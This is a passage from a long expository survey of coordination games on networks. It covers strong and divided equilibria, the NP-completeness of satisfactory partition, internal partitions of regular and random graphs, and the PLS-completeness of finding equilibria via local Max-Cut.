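The two phases can also produce a colouring that no group can improve on. This is easier with two-way links. Apt and colleagues proved in 2015 that, in a two-colour game without weights, every sequence of profitable group moves ends. When a group moves, every member switches to its other colour, so a link between two members matches afterwards if and only if it matched before. The members' gains therefore come entirely from links to nodes outside the group, and those nodes together gain the same amount. Each move raises the total payoff by twice the group's gain. Since the total cannot rise forever, the moves must end, and any colouring with the highest total payoff is a strong equilibrium.

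With one-way links, group moves can go on forever, because each move on the three-node ring is a move by a group of one. The two phases still work if groups may move. In the blue phase, a group of red nodes turns blue together whenever every member gains, and in the red phase, groups of blue nodes turn red under the same condition. Each move changes the colour of at least one node, so the two phases again take at most 2n moves.

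To see that the result is a strong equilibrium, suppose that some group could still gain by switching colours, and let L be the members that would turn blue. L is not empty, since otherwise the red phase would not have ended. The members that would turn red can only reduce what L gets from blue, so L would also gain by moving without them. There are two cases.

- Some members of L were red at the end of the blue phase. The rest of L was already blue then, and at least as many other nodes were blue as now. These red members would have gained by turning blue together, so the blue phase could not have ended.
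- All members of L were blue at the end of the blue phase and turned red later. Let i be one of the first to do so. Just before i's move, all of L was blue, along with at least as many other nodes as now, so i earned at least as much as it would if L turned blue again. Its move raised its payoff, and later switches to red cannot have lowered it. So i now earns more than it would if L turned blue, and it would not take part.

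Both possibilities lead to a contradiction. Apt and colleagues published a version of this proof in 2016 with an error in its last step, which they corrected in 2019. Like the proof for single moves, this proof uses only the join-the-crowd property, so it also covers weights and bonuses.

An algorithm can find a group of red nodes that would all gain by turning blue without trying every group. It starts with all red nodes that have blue on their lists and repeatedly removes any node that would not gain if the remaining ones turned blue together. The check is repeated because each removal can reduce what the others would gain. No member of a group that could gain is ever removed, because it would gain even if only that group moved. What remains is therefore the largest group that can gain, or nothing if there is none. One such search takes O(n + |E|) steps and there are at most 2n moves, so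 finding a strong equilibrium takes O(n² + n|E|) steps.

### When some nodes prefer to differ

Everything above depends on the join-the-crowd property, and *anti-coordinating* nodes, which prefer to differ from their neighbours, do not have it. A single such node can leave a game without an equilibrium. *Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games* (2020) repeats a known example with two linked nodes. One prefers to match and the other to differ, so in every colouring one of them would gain by switching. The two-phase proof fails because an anti-coordinating node that gained by turning blue in the blue phase may gain by turning back to red once more of its neighbours are blue.

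The difficulty comes from combining nodes that prefer to match with nodes that prefer to differ. If every node prefers to differ and the links are two-way, the number of mismatching links is an exact potential, so an equilibrium exists. *On games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents* (Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues, 2019) studies networks in which every node is linked to every other and nodes may differ in the share of others that must choose a colour before they respond. On these networks, games with only one kind of node have a potential, while mixed games do not. For mixed games, the paper gives a condition on these shares that determines whether an equilibrium exists, and a method that lists all equilibria when it does. With one-way links, there may be no equilibrium even when all nodes are of the same kind. For example, if three nodes in a one-way ring all prefer to differ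 from their predecessor, two colours are not enough to satisfy all three.

A mixed game on a two-way network has an equilibrium if the coordinating nodes are sufficiently connected to one another. Suppose there are no bonuses and at least half of each coordinating node's neighbours are also coordinating nodes. If all the coordinating nodes choose blue, none can gain by switching, whatever the anti-coordinating nodes do. Their colours then act as fixed bonuses for the anti-coordinating nodes, which can reach an equilibrium among themselves. *Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games* proves a general version of this result and uses it to find two equilibria in a network with four coordinating nodes. *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (2021) gives a similar condition for equilibria in which all coordinating nodes agree.

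## Divided equilibria: when a network can settle on two colours at once

In this section, links are two-way with weight 1, there are no bonuses, and every node can choose every colour. Finding a consensus equilibrium is then trivial, because all nodes can choose the same colour. The network may also have a divided equilibrium, but nobody knows a fast general method for telling whether it does.

A node keeps its colour as long as no other colour has more of its neighbours. With two colours, a colouring is therefore an equilibrium exactly when every node shares its colour with at least half of its neighbours. With three or more colours the requirement is weaker, because a node compares its own colour with each of the others separately. For example, a node with ten neighbours will keep its colour when only four of them share it, if the other six are split three and three between two other colours.

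Some simple networks show how much the arrangement of the links matters. *The satisfactory partition problem* (Bazgan, Tuza and Vanderpooten, 2006) lists most of these cases for two colours.

- *Complete graphs*, in which every node is linked to every other, have no divided equilibrium. Take two linked nodes with the same other neighbours, one blue and one red. The blue node stays only if more of those other neighbours are blue than red, and the red node stays only if more are red than blue. Such a pair must therefore have the same colour, and in a complete graph every pair is of this kind.
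- *Stars* have none either, because each outer node has only the centre to match.
- *Rings* of four or more nodes have one. Any division into two stretches of at least two nodes each will do.
- *Trees* that are not stars have one. Some link in such a tree has ends that both have other neighbours, and the two sides of that link can take different colours.
- *Complete bipartite graphs* consist of two sides, with every node linked to all nodes of the other side and none of its own. If both sides have an even number of nodes, colouring half of each side blue and half red gives an equilibrium. If one side has an odd number, the nodes opposite all see the same majority and choose the same colour, and the odd side then follows them.

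The last case depends on there being only two colours. With three nodes on each side and three colours, the nodes can form three linked pairs, each with its own colour. Every node then has one neighbour of each colour, so it cannot gain by switching.

### Cohesive groups

*Contagion* (Morris 2000) studies when a choice made by a few players spreads through an infinite network. A group whose members are linked mostly to one another can stop the spread. Morris calls a group *p-cohesive* if every member has at least a share p of its neighbours inside the group. When two colours are worth the same, a divided equilibrium is a division of the network into two ½-cohesive groups. When they are worth different amounts, the two required shares differ but still add up to 1. In Neary's example from the previous section, the blue nodes must form a 0.6-cohesive group and the red nodes a 0.4-cohesive one.

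A divided equilibrium exists if the network contains two ½-cohesive groups with no node in common, even if they cover only a small part of the network. Bazgan and colleagues prove this by adding the remaining nodes to the two groups one at a time. The blue phase of the two-phase procedure also produces a divided equilibrium if the first group starts blue and all other nodes start red. No node in the first group gains by leaving blue, and no node in the second gains by switching to it, because each has at least half of its neighbours in its own group. Nodes that turn blue during the phase have no reason to turn back, so it ends in an equilibrium with both colours in use. The set of all nodes is always ½-cohesive, so the difficulty is not in finding one such group but in finding two that don't overlap.

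### Small cuts

An equilibrium is the local version of a minimum cut, so finding the smallest cut that leaves at least one node on each side can give a divided equilibrium. If that cut has two or more nodes on each side, it is a divided equilibrium, because a node that gained by switching would make the cut smaller and still leave both sides occupied.

Isolating a single node means cutting all its links. So if the smallest cut has fewer links than any node has neighbours, it cannot isolate a single node, and it is a divided equilibrium. Standard methods find a smallest cut, and therefore the equilibrium, in polynomial time. *Satisfactory graph partition, variants, and generalizations* (Bazgan, Tuza and Vanderpooten, 2010) collects several such conditions. For example, a divided equilibrium exists if the network can be disconnected by removing a set of nodes no larger than half the smallest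 number of neighbours any node has.

A network that fails the test can still have a divided equilibrium. In a complete bipartite graph with four nodes on each side, the smallest cut isolates one node and has 4 links. The colouring that splits each side in half is a divided equilibrium with a cut of 8 links, a local minimum that a search for the smallest cut would miss.

### Why the general question is NP-complete

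Michael Gerber and Daniel Kobler introduced the two-colour question in 1998 under the name *Satisfactory Partition*. They illustrated it with a conference outing on two boats, where each participant should know at least as many people on their own boat as on the other. Both boats must be used, because otherwise putting everyone on one boat would be a solution. Gerber and Kobler proved that the problem is NP-hard when the nodes or the links have weights. The version without weights remained open until Bazgan and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete.

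The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard. A *clique* is a group of nodes that are all linked to one another, and the problem is to decide whether a network G with an even number n of nodes contains a clique of n/2 nodes. The proof turns this into the problem of deciding whether a larger network has a divided equilibrium with equally many nodes of each colour.

Let p be the number of pairs of nodes in G that have no link. The larger network contains G and two cliques, F and T, with 2p + 1 nodes each. Every node of G is linked to all of T, and to all of F except one node for each other node of G that is not its neighbour. Finally, each node in G, F and T is linked to a new node of its own, which has no other neighbour and must therefore copy its colour.

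Bazgan and colleagues show that in an equilibrium with equal halves, F has one colour, T has the other, and G splits evenly. Say that F is blue and T is red. Take a blue node v of G that has x blue and y red neighbours within G. It lacks n − 1 − x − y links to F. Counting its partner, it has

- (2p + 1) − (n − 1 − x − y) + x + 1 blue neighbours, and
- (2p + 1) + y red neighbours.

Node v stays blue if the first number is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to x ≥ n/2 − 1. G has only n/2 − 1 other blue nodes, so v must be linked to all of them. The same is true of every blue node in G, so they form a clique of n/2 nodes. Conversely, if G contains such a clique, giving the clique the colour of F and the rest of G the colour of T produces an equilibrium.

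A second step removes the requirement of equal halves. To a network with N nodes, Bazgan and colleagues add two cliques of N/2 nodes. Each new node is linked to every other node except one counterpart in the other new clique, so it adopts whichever colour is more common. The new nodes cannot all be blue in a divided equilibrium, since a red node of the original network would have N new blue neighbours and fewer than N red ones. Bazgan and colleagues prove that each new node and its counterpart must have opposite colours, and that this is stable only if the original network is evenly split. Every original node then has N/2 new neighbours of each colour, which cancel out, so the original network must be in equilibrium by itself.

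A fast method for detecting divided equilibria would also detect large cliques. The problem is also hard with more colours. Bazgan and colleagues prove that, for every fixed k of at least 3, it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has an equilibrium that uses all k colours.

The problem is hard because a solution must avoid consensus. If nodes instead prefer to differ from their neighbours, consensus is not an equilibrium in any network with at least one link, so every improvement path ends in a divided equilibrium after at most |E| moves.

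Michael Stiebitz proved in 1996 that every network with at least two nodes has a division in which each node is at most one neighbour short of the number it needs, which is half its neighbours, rounded up. Bazgan and colleagues later found a polynomial-time method for producing such a division. A node that is one neighbour short would gain at most 2 by switching, so if nodes switched only for a gain of more than 2, every such network would have a stable division that a computer could find quickly. If nodes switch for any gain, deciding whether a stable division exists is NP-complete.

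### Networks where the question is easy

When every node has three or four neighbours, each needs at least two of them in its own group. Every ring is therefore a ½-cohesive group, and every ½-cohesive group contains a ring. So such a network has a two-colour equilibrium exactly when it contains two rings with no node in common, which a known algorithm can check in polynomial time. Bazgan and colleagues extend the method to all networks in which no node has more than four neighbours. Their NP-completeness reduction creates nodes with very many neighbours, and they left open whether the problem is NP-complete under some fixed limit above four.

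The problem is also easier on networks with a simple overall structure. Gaikwad, Maity and Tripathi (2020) studied three measures of this simplicity in *The Satisfactory Partition Problem*.

*Neighbourhood diversity* is the number of types of node, where two nodes have the same type if they have the same neighbours apart from each other. Linked nodes of the same type always share a colour in an equilibrium, by the argument for complete graphs. With k types, the algorithm tries all 3^k ways of labelling each type as all blue, all red or mixed. For each labelling, it solves a system of inequalities in at most k whole-number unknowns, which are the numbers of blue nodes of each type. The running time may grow steeply with k, but for any fixed k it grows only moderately with the size of the network.

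*Clique-width* is the number of labels needed to build a network by merging smaller pieces and linking all nodes with one label to all nodes with another. Complete graphs have a low clique-width despite their many links. For clique-width c, the algorithm follows the construction and records, for each label, how many nodes are in each group and how close the least satisfied node in each group is to switching. It takes O(n^(8c)) steps, which is polynomial for fixed c but of little practical use, since c = 3 gives n^24.

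*Treewidth* measures how far a network is from being a tree. The problem can be solved in polynomial time for every fixed treewidth. Gaikwad and colleagues show that when some nodes must be blue and others red, the exponent in the running time probably has to grow with the treewidth. They did not prove this for the original problem, where no node's colour is fixed in advance.

That last version looks like a game with colour lists, for which the two-phase procedure finds an equilibrium quickly. In the game, however, a node with only blue on its list is always satisfied because it has no alternative. In the problem of Gaikwad and colleagues, a node that must be blue also needs at least half of its neighbours to be blue.

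### Finding a second local optimum

Divided equilibria are one example of a wider pattern. Kobayashi, Kurita and Yamaguchi (2025), in *Finding One Local Optimum Is Easy*, study problems without weights in which step-by-step improvement quickly reaches a solution that no small change can improve. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a second such solution exists in the following cases:

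- independent sets, which are groups of nodes with no links among them, when a small change means removing up to k − 1 nodes and adding a larger number, for any fixed k of at least 2;
- cliques, vertex covers, dominating sets and feedback vertex sets, with corresponding small changes;
- Max 2SAT, where the aim is to satisfy as many two-variable conditions as possible and a small change reverses one variable;
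- stable cuts, which are divisions into two groups such that moving one node never increases the number of links between them.

They also cover a variant of satisfiability in which flipping every variable in a solution gives another solution. Solutions therefore come in pairs, and the hard question is whether a third exists.

Stable cuts are the equilibria of the two-colour game in which nodes prefer to differ. The proof by Kobayashi and colleagues uses networks in which two nodes may share several links, and it leaves the case of single links open. They do not treat the game in which nodes prefer to match. In that game, the all-blue and all-red colourings count as the same solution, an undivided network, so any second solution is a divided equilibrium. The proof by Bazgan and colleagues, published nearly twenty years earlier, therefore gives the corresponding result for coordination, and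 it needs only single links.

A second solution is sometimes easy to find. For *matchings*, which are sets of links that share no nodes, Kobayashi and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for each fixed k.

### Regular networks

In an *r-regular* network, every node has exactly r neighbours. Matt DeVos asked whether, for each r, all but finitely many r-regular networks have a two-colour divided equilibrium, which graph theorists call an *internal* or *friendly partition*. The exceptions include the complete graph with r + 1 nodes.

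Khurram Shafique and Ronald Dutton settled the cases of three and four neighbours in 2002. Ban and Linial settled the case of six in *Internal Partitions of Regular Graphs* (2013), and Lin and Zeng settled five and eight in *Internal partitions of 5-regular and 8-regular graphs* (October 2026).

| Neighbours per node | Networks with a two-colour divided equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 2 | all except the ring of three |
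| 3 | all except the complete graph on four nodes and the complete bipartite graph with three nodes on each side |
| 4 | all except the complete graph on five nodes |
| 5 | all with at least 10 million nodes |
| 6 | all with at least 12 nodes |
| 7 | open |
| 8 | all with at least 10 million nodes |
| 9 or more | open |

For even numbers of neighbours, Linial and Louis (2017) proved in *Asymptotically Almost Every 2r-regular Graph has an Internal Partition* that the share of networks with a divided equilibrium approaches 100% as the number of nodes grows. Odd numbers are harder because half the neighbours must be rounded up, so a node with five neighbours needs three on its side, as many as a node with six. Bärnkopf, Nagy and Paulovics (2021) came close for five neighbours in *A note on internal partitions*, showing that every such network contains two cohesive groups that share at most about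 a quarter of the nodes. A divided equilibrium requires two groups that share none.

Lin and Zeng closed this gap with a *minimum bisection*, which splits the network into two halves that differ in size by at most one node and have as few links as possible between them. They prove that in a large enough network each half contains a ½-cohesive group, and the two groups can then be extended to a divided equilibrium.

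Suppose one half, B, had no group of nodes that each have at least half of their neighbours in the group. Then we could remove the nodes of B one by one so that each, when removed, had fewer than half of its neighbours among those left in B. Moving the first few of these nodes to the other half reduces the number of links between the halves. Moving the same number of nodes back restores the balance, and because the original bisection was minimal, this must add at least as many links between the halves as the first step removed. This limits how many links any small set of nodes in the other half can have among themselves. Lin and Zeng then show by counting that a large network always has a small set that exceeds this limit.

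They do not claim that 10 million is the lowest possible threshold. The proof also gives no fast way to find the equilibrium, because finding a minimum bisection is NP-hard.

All these results fix the number of neighbours first and then let the network grow. If both can grow, there are infinitely many exceptions. Ban and Linial found regular networks without a divided equilibrium in which the number of neighbours and the number of non-neighbours are both arbitrarily large.

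### Random networks

The standard random network G(n, ½) has n nodes, and each pair is linked independently with probability ½. Zoltán Füredi conjectured in 1988 that such a network can almost certainly be divided into equal halves so that nearly every node has at least as many neighbours on its own side as on the other. The requirement of equal halves is important because, without it, colouring a node with the fewest neighbours red and all others blue would satisfy every node except the red one in any connected network of three or more nodes.

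*Friendly bisections of random graphs* (2021) proved the conjecture. Minzer, Sah and Sawhney (2023), in *On Perfectly Friendly Bisections of Random Graphs*, then extended the result from nearly every node to every node. With a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, there is an equal division in which every node has at least c√n more neighbours on its own side than on the other, for some constant c above zero. This division is therefore a strict equilibrium, and it would remain one under any bonuses smaller than c√n. A random division also produces differences of the order of √n, but they favour a node's own side only about half the time.

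Players may not reach a divided equilibrium even when one exists. McAlister and Fefferman (2024), in *Insights into the Structured Coordination Game with Neutral Options through Simulation*, simulated best-response play from random starting colours. In larger networks of n players, play almost always ended in consensus once the number of links passed roughly ½ n log n, about the level at which a random network becomes connected. They conjecture that over some range of densities nearly all random networks have divided equilibria, but that the chance of reaching one from a random start falls to zero as the network grows.

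### Borders on planar networks

A network is *planar* if it can be drawn on paper without any links crossing. The drawing divides the paper into regions, including the region outside the network. The *dual* network has a node for each region and, for every original link, a link joining the regions on either side of it. Each original node lies inside one region of the dual, and the links around that region correspond to the node's links.

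McAlister pictures equilibria as borders by marking each dual link that corresponds to a mismatching link. The marked links trace the borders between colours. With two colours, a node that switches reverses the marks around its region of the dual, so it gains exactly when more than half of the links around that region were marked. A two-colour colouring is therefore an equilibrium exactly when reversing the marks around any single region would not shorten the borders.

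The corners and edges of a cube form a planar network with a divided equilibrium, in which the top four corners are blue and the bottom four are red. The dual is an octahedron, and the border is the ring of four links around its middle. Each triangular region has only one of its three links on the border, so no switch shortens it. The corners and edges of a tetrahedron form the complete graph on four nodes, whose dual is another tetrahedron. Any closed border on that dual includes at least two of the three links around some region, so a switch can always shorten it and the network has no divided equilibrium. McAlister compares the border to a rubber band on a solid, which either catches on its shape or slides off.

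With three or more colours, the correspondence works in only one direction. Borders that no rearrangement around one region can shorten always give an equilibrium, but an equilibrium may have borders that such a rearrangement can shorten, because some rearrangements do not correspond to a switch by any single node. McAlister points out that searching the dual for locally shortest borders is no faster than searching for equilibria.

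He also compares divided equilibria with the divisions that network scientists use to detect communities. These usually maximize *modularity*, which is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share one would expect by chance given the nodes' numbers of neighbours. In a regular network,

modularity = M/|E| − the sum of (group size/n)² over all groups,

where M is the number of matching links. The first term is the potential divided by a constant, and the second penalizes large groups. For consensus the two terms cancel and modularity is 0. Splitting a ring of six into halves gives 4/6 − 1/2 = 1/6, so both criteria accept the division. Splitting a ring of four into pairs gives 2/4 − 1/2 = 0, no better than consensus, although the division is an equilibrium.

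Some divisions that maximize modularity are not equilibria, and some equilibria do not maximize it. Each node's equilibrium condition depends only on its neighbours' groups, while modularity also depends on the sizes of all the groups. McAlister conjectures that a network has no strict divided equilibria if none of its divisions has higher modularity than consensus. The ring of four is consistent with this, since its divided equilibria are not strict.

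## Weighted two-way links: an equilibrium exists but may be hard to find

A two-way network with weighted links always has an equilibrium, because the total weight of the matching links is an exact potential. However, the potential no longer guarantees a fast way to find one. With whole-number weights, each improving move raises the potential by at least 1, so the only bound it gives on the number of moves is the total weight. For example, if a network has 100 links with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^99, the weights take only 5,050 binary digits to store, but the bound is 2^100 − 1 moves.

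The difficulty comes from how large the weights can be. Boodaghians, Kulkarni and Mehta (2018) point out in *Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games* that step-by-step improvement is fast if the weights are whole numbers no larger than some fixed power of n. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, hardness in local search typically depends on allowing arbitrary weights. Large weights don't cause this difficulty in two-colour games, because the two-phase procedure needs at most 2n moves whatever the weights are.

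### Exponentially long improvement paths

The high limit on the number of moves allows long paths, and the proof that they occur comes from a problem about cuts in weighted networks. A cut divides the nodes into two sides, and its weight is the total weight of the links between them. *Max-Cut* is the problem of finding the heaviest cut. *Local Max-Cut* requires only a stable cut, which no single node can make heavier by changing sides. Such a cut is an equilibrium of the two-colour game in which each node earns the weight of its links to neighbours with the *other* colour.

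Burkhard Monien and Tobias Tscheuschner constructed networks with at most four neighbours per node on which every sequence of improving moves from a certain starting cut is exponentially long. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) reports that Michel and Scott have since found a much simpler construction.

These nodes prefer to differ from their neighbours, but a doubled network like the one used for simultaneous moves turns their long sequences of improving moves into improvement paths of a matching game. Give each node u two copies, u′ and u″. For each link u–v of weight w, link u′ to v″ and u″ to v′, both with weight w. Colour u′ like u, and give u″ the opposite colour. Then u′ matches v″ exactly when u and v have different colours, and the same holds for u″ and v′, so u′ and u″ each earn in the matching game what u earns in the original game.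 If u gains by switching, u′ can switch for the same gain. Then u″ can too, because the copies are not linked to each other, so each improving move in the original game becomes two in the matching game.

Improvement paths can be exponentially long even in a two-colour matching game with positive weights, no bonuses and at most four neighbours per node. Yet finding an equilibrium of this game is trivial, because all nodes choosing blue is an equilibrium. Long improvement paths therefore don't prove that an equilibrium is hard to find by other methods.

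The same can happen with general payoff tables on a line of nodes. *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (2026) constructs a line of 2n + 1 nodes, each with five options, and a starting point from which exactly one move is profitable at every step. The sequence ends after 2^(n+3) − 7 moves, or 8,388,601 for a line of 41 nodes. But a computer can quickly find an equilibrium by working along the line from one end. For each option of the current node, it records the highest potential that the nodes so far can reach, which takes at most 25 comparisons per link. The choices that give the highest potential for the whole line are an equilibrium.

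### PLS and local Max-Cut

Computer scientists show that a problem is hard for every method by comparing it with other problems. David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class PLS for this purpose in 1988. Local Max-Cut belongs to PLS. Its solutions are cuts, the score of a cut is its weight, and a small change moves one node to the other side.

Elsässer and Tscheuschner (2010), in *Settling the Complexity of Local Max-Cut (Almost) Completely*, define a *reduction* from problem P to problem Q in PLS as two fast translations. One turns every instance of P into an instance of Q, and the other turns every local optimum of the Q instance into a local optimum of the P instance. A fast method for Q then gives a fast method for P. A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if every problem in PLS reduces to it.

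The first PLS-complete problem was Circuit-Flip. An instance is a logic circuit whose output is read as a binary number, and the task is to find an input for which changing any single bit does not raise the output. Alejandro Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that local Max-Cut is also PLS-complete. Their reductions preserve facts about improvement paths, so some local Max-Cut instances have starting points that are exponentially many moves away from every local optimum. Finding a local optimum that improving moves can reach from a *given* start is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Researchers generally believe that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

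### From local Max-Cut to a network coordination game

Cai and Daskalakis proved in *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games* (2011) that finding a pure Nash equilibrium of a network coordination game is PLS-complete, by a reduction from local Max-Cut.

1. Keep the nodes and links of the Max-Cut network, and give each node the options 0 and 1.
2. On a link of weight w, pay w to both ends if they choose different options, and nothing if they choose the same one. Both ends always get the same payoff, so this is a network coordination game.
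3. Read each combination of choices as a cut, with the nodes that choose 0 on one side and those that choose 1 on the other.
4. Each link in the cut pays w to two nodes, so half the total payoff equals the weight of the cut. Half the total payoff is also an exact potential, so a node's switch changes the weight of the cut by exactly what the node gains.
5. It follows that no node can gain by switching exactly when no single move makes the cut heavier. The equilibria are the solutions to local Max-Cut.

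The reduction shows that finding an equilibrium is at least as hard as any problem in PLS. The problem is also in PLS, so it is PLS-complete.

For example, take a triangle in which link 1–2 has weight 4, link 2–3 has weight 3 and link 1–3 has weight 2.

| Cut | Weight | Payoffs of nodes 1 to 3 | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| all on one side | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | node 1 gains 6, node 2 gains 7, node 3 gains 5 |
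| node 3 alone | 5 | 2, 3, 5 | node 1 gains 2, node 2 gains 1 |
| node 1 alone | 6 | 6, 4, 2 | node 3 gains 1 |
| node 2 alone | 7 | 4, 7, 3 | nobody |

A node's gain from switching equals the difference between the weights of the cuts before and after the switch. If node 3 is alone on one side and node 2 joins it, node 1 is left alone on the other side and the weight of the cut rises from 5 to 6.

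### The effect of the number of neighbours

The networks in Schäffer and Yannakakis's proof have nodes with very many neighbours. Later work narrowed down how many neighbours a node needs for the problem to be hard.

| Maximum number of neighbours per node | Improvement sequences | Finding a local Max-Cut |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | O(n²) moves at most | polynomial time |
| 4 | exponentially long from some starting cuts | open |
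| 5 or more | exponentially long from some starting cuts | PLS-complete |

Svatopluk Poljak proved in 1995 that a local optimum is easy to find when each player has three neighbours. Finding the heaviest cut in these networks is still NP-complete. Elsässer and Tscheuschner proved that finding a local optimum is PLS-complete with five neighbours. The case of four was still open in October 2026, according to *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP*.

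The proof for five neighbours shows why large weights are needed. Elsässer and Tscheuschner start from Circuit-Flip and build a network that imitates the circuit. Some of its nodes compare two binary numbers. Each such node has one pair of neighbours per digit, and its links to the two neighbours in a pair have equal weight. This weight at least doubles with each more significant digit. If the two neighbours in a pair have different colours, their effects on the node cancel. The heaviest pair with two equal colours therefore decides the node's colour, just as the first digit in which two numbers differ decides which number is larger. Comparing numbers with m digits requires weights that differ by a factor of at least 2^(m−1). Elsässer and Tscheuschner then replace each comparing node with a group of nodes that have at most five neighbours each and together represent the same result in every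 equilibrium.

### Why the reduction does not cover colour matching

The links in this reduction reward mismatching. To see how much this matters, write A(x, y) for the payoff from a link when one end chooses x and the other y, where x and y are 0 or 1. When a neighbour switches from 0 to 1, a node's gain from choosing 1 instead of 0 rises by

κ = A(1,1) + A(0,0) − A(1,0) − A(0,1).

A matching link of weight w has κ = 2w, and a Max-Cut link has κ = −2w. Adding a constant to all four payoffs leaves κ unchanged, because the constant is added twice and subtracted twice. Suppose both ends of a link get −w if they match and 0 otherwise. Adding w to every payoff gives them 0 for a match and w for a mismatch. No payoff is negative now, but the players still do better by mismatching. So a network coordination game with only positive payoffs is not necessarily a matching game with positive weights.

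Swapping the names of the two options at one end of a link reverses the sign of κ. On a bipartite network, swapping the names for all nodes on one side turns every Max-Cut link into a matching link. On a triangle of Max-Cut links this is impossible, because each node's swap reverses two of the three links, so the number of mismatching links stays odd.

The theorem of Cai and Daskalakis therefore applies to network coordination games in the wide sense. It also applies to two-colour matching games if weights may be negative, since a matching link of weight −w is, up to a constant, a Max-Cut link of weight w. If all weights are positive, an equilibrium of the two-colour matching game remains easy to find.

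### Three or more colours with positive weights

The corresponding question for three or more colours matters only if nodes have different lists or bonuses, because otherwise consensus is an equilibrium. The nearest results concern *discrete preference games*, which Flavio Chierichetti, Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren introduced in 2013. Each player i picks a point z_i from a finite set in which every two points have a distance d, and also has a preferred point s_i. The player wants to minimize

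α·d(s_i, z_i) + (1 − α) × (the sum of d(z_i, z_j) over all neighbours j),

where α is between 0 and 1. If all distances between different points are 1, this is a coordination game on a graph in which a match is worth 1 and the preferred colour has a bonus of α/(1 − α).

Lolakapuri, Bhaskar and colleagues (2019) proved in *Computational Aspects of Equilibria in Discrete Preference Games* that finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete when links have weights, even if there are only 12 points, all distances are 1 or 2, and each player has a bounded number of neighbours. They start from a Max-Cut network with at most five neighbours per node and divide its nodes into six classes, with no links inside a class. Each class has two points of its own, one for each side of the cut. Two extra players with heavy links ensure that a node picks one of its class's two points. Points for different sides are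 at distance 1 and points for the same side at distance 2, so each node prefers its neighbours to be on the other side.

Lolakapuri and colleagues describe this as hardness in a purely coordination game because two players are always best off at the same point, but in their construction neighbours belong to different classes and never choose the same point. The hardness comes from the difference between near and far mismatches. If all distances were 1, all mismatches would be equally bad, as in colour matching, and the nodes of the Max-Cut network would be indifferent between their two points. Lolakapuri and colleagues also prove PLS-completeness without weights on the links, for α above ½, but there the distances serve as the weights. Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos (2024), in *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search*, show that a version of local Max-Cut with more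 than two sides is PLS-hard, but this game also rewards mismatching.

None of these papers proves that weighted colour matching with three or more colours is PLS-complete or gives a polynomial-time method for it. In 2022, Ishizuka and Kamiyama suggested further research on games with three or more points at equal distances.

Colour lists can make a matching link work like a Max-Cut link, which suggests that three colours may be harder than two. Suppose the nodes of a Max-Cut network can be divided into three classes with no links inside a class. The classes get the lists {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, a}, and in each list the first colour stands for side 0 and the second for side 1. Suppose a Max-Cut link of weight w joins a node u in the first class to a node v in the second. These two nodes can match only on b. Their matching link gets weight 2w, u gets a bonus of w for choosing a, and v gets a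 bonus of w for choosing c.

| Colour of u | Colour of v | Sides | Link | Bonuses | Contribution to the potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | same | 0 | w | w |
| a | c | opposite | 0 | 2w | 2w |
| b | b | opposite | 2w | 0 | 2w |
| b | c | same | 0 | w | w |

The link and its bonuses contribute w more to the potential when the nodes are on opposite sides. The same construction works for the other two pairs of classes, because the lists follow one another in a circle. The potential is therefore the weight of the cut plus a constant, and the equilibria are exactly the solutions to local Max-Cut.

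Weighted three-colour matching with lists and bonuses is thus at least as hard as local Max-Cut on networks whose nodes can be divided into three classes with no links inside any class. A proof that local Max-Cut is PLS-complete on those networks would show that the matching problem is PLS-complete too. Elsässer and Tscheuschner's theorem doesn't provide that proof, because it covers networks with at most five neighbours per node, which may need as many as six classes.

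### Cases with a fast method

Ishizuka and Kamiyama study discrete preference games with unweighted links and three or more colours at equal distances from one another. They show that best responses reach an equilibrium in O(n²) moves if α is constant. The number of moves also has a bound that does not depend on α. Let β = α/(1 − α) be the bonus for the preferred colour when each match is worth 1. A node's number of matches is a whole number, so replacing a bonus of 2.1 or 2.9 with 2.5 does not change which moves are profitable. A bonus larger than a node's number of neighbours can be replaced with that number plus ½. After these replacements, every move gains at least ½ and the potential never exceeds 3|E| + n/2, so no improvement path has more than 6|E| + n moves.

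**Options arranged in a tree.** Lolakapuri and colleagues give a fast method for finding an equilibrium when the options are the nodes of a tree and distances are measured along its branches. All players start at the root. A player moves from its current node to a child whenever this lowers its cost, and the method stops when no player can lower its cost this way. With n players and p nodes, there are at most pn moves. A player moves to a child only if at least half of the weight that matters to it, from neighbours and preferences, lies at or below that child. Players only move away from the root, so this weight stays at or below that child and the player never has a reason to go back.

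The method also works with weighted and one-way links. With two colours, which form a tree with two points, it amounts to one phase of the two-phase procedure, starting from consensus. Three points at equal distances do not form a tree in this way, because on a line a–b–c the distance from a to c is twice the distance from a to b.

**Options with several independent parts.** An option may combine positions on several scales, such as economic and social policy, with distances added over the scales. Lolakapuri and colleagues solve each scale separately and combine the results. Ishizuka and Kamiyama extend this to parts that need not be scales, provided that an equilibrium can be found quickly for each part and distances still add up.

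Daskalakis and Papadimitriou found a polynomial-time method for finding a pure Nash equilibrium in networks whose treewidth grows no faster than log n. It works for general payoff tables, and therefore for weighted colour matching with any number of colours. Apt and colleagues also found a polynomial-time method for networks with at most one ring.

Ishizuka and Kamiyama add some rectangular grids, whose treewidth can be much larger. Each player in the grid chooses a pair (x, y), and the distance between two pairs is the distance between their x values plus the distance between their y values. The preferred x must depend only on the player's row and the preferred y only on the column. The method solves one game on a line of rows and another on a line of columns, and the player in row i and column j takes x from row i and y from column j. Ishizuka and Kamiyama acknowledge that these conditions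 are somewhat artificial.

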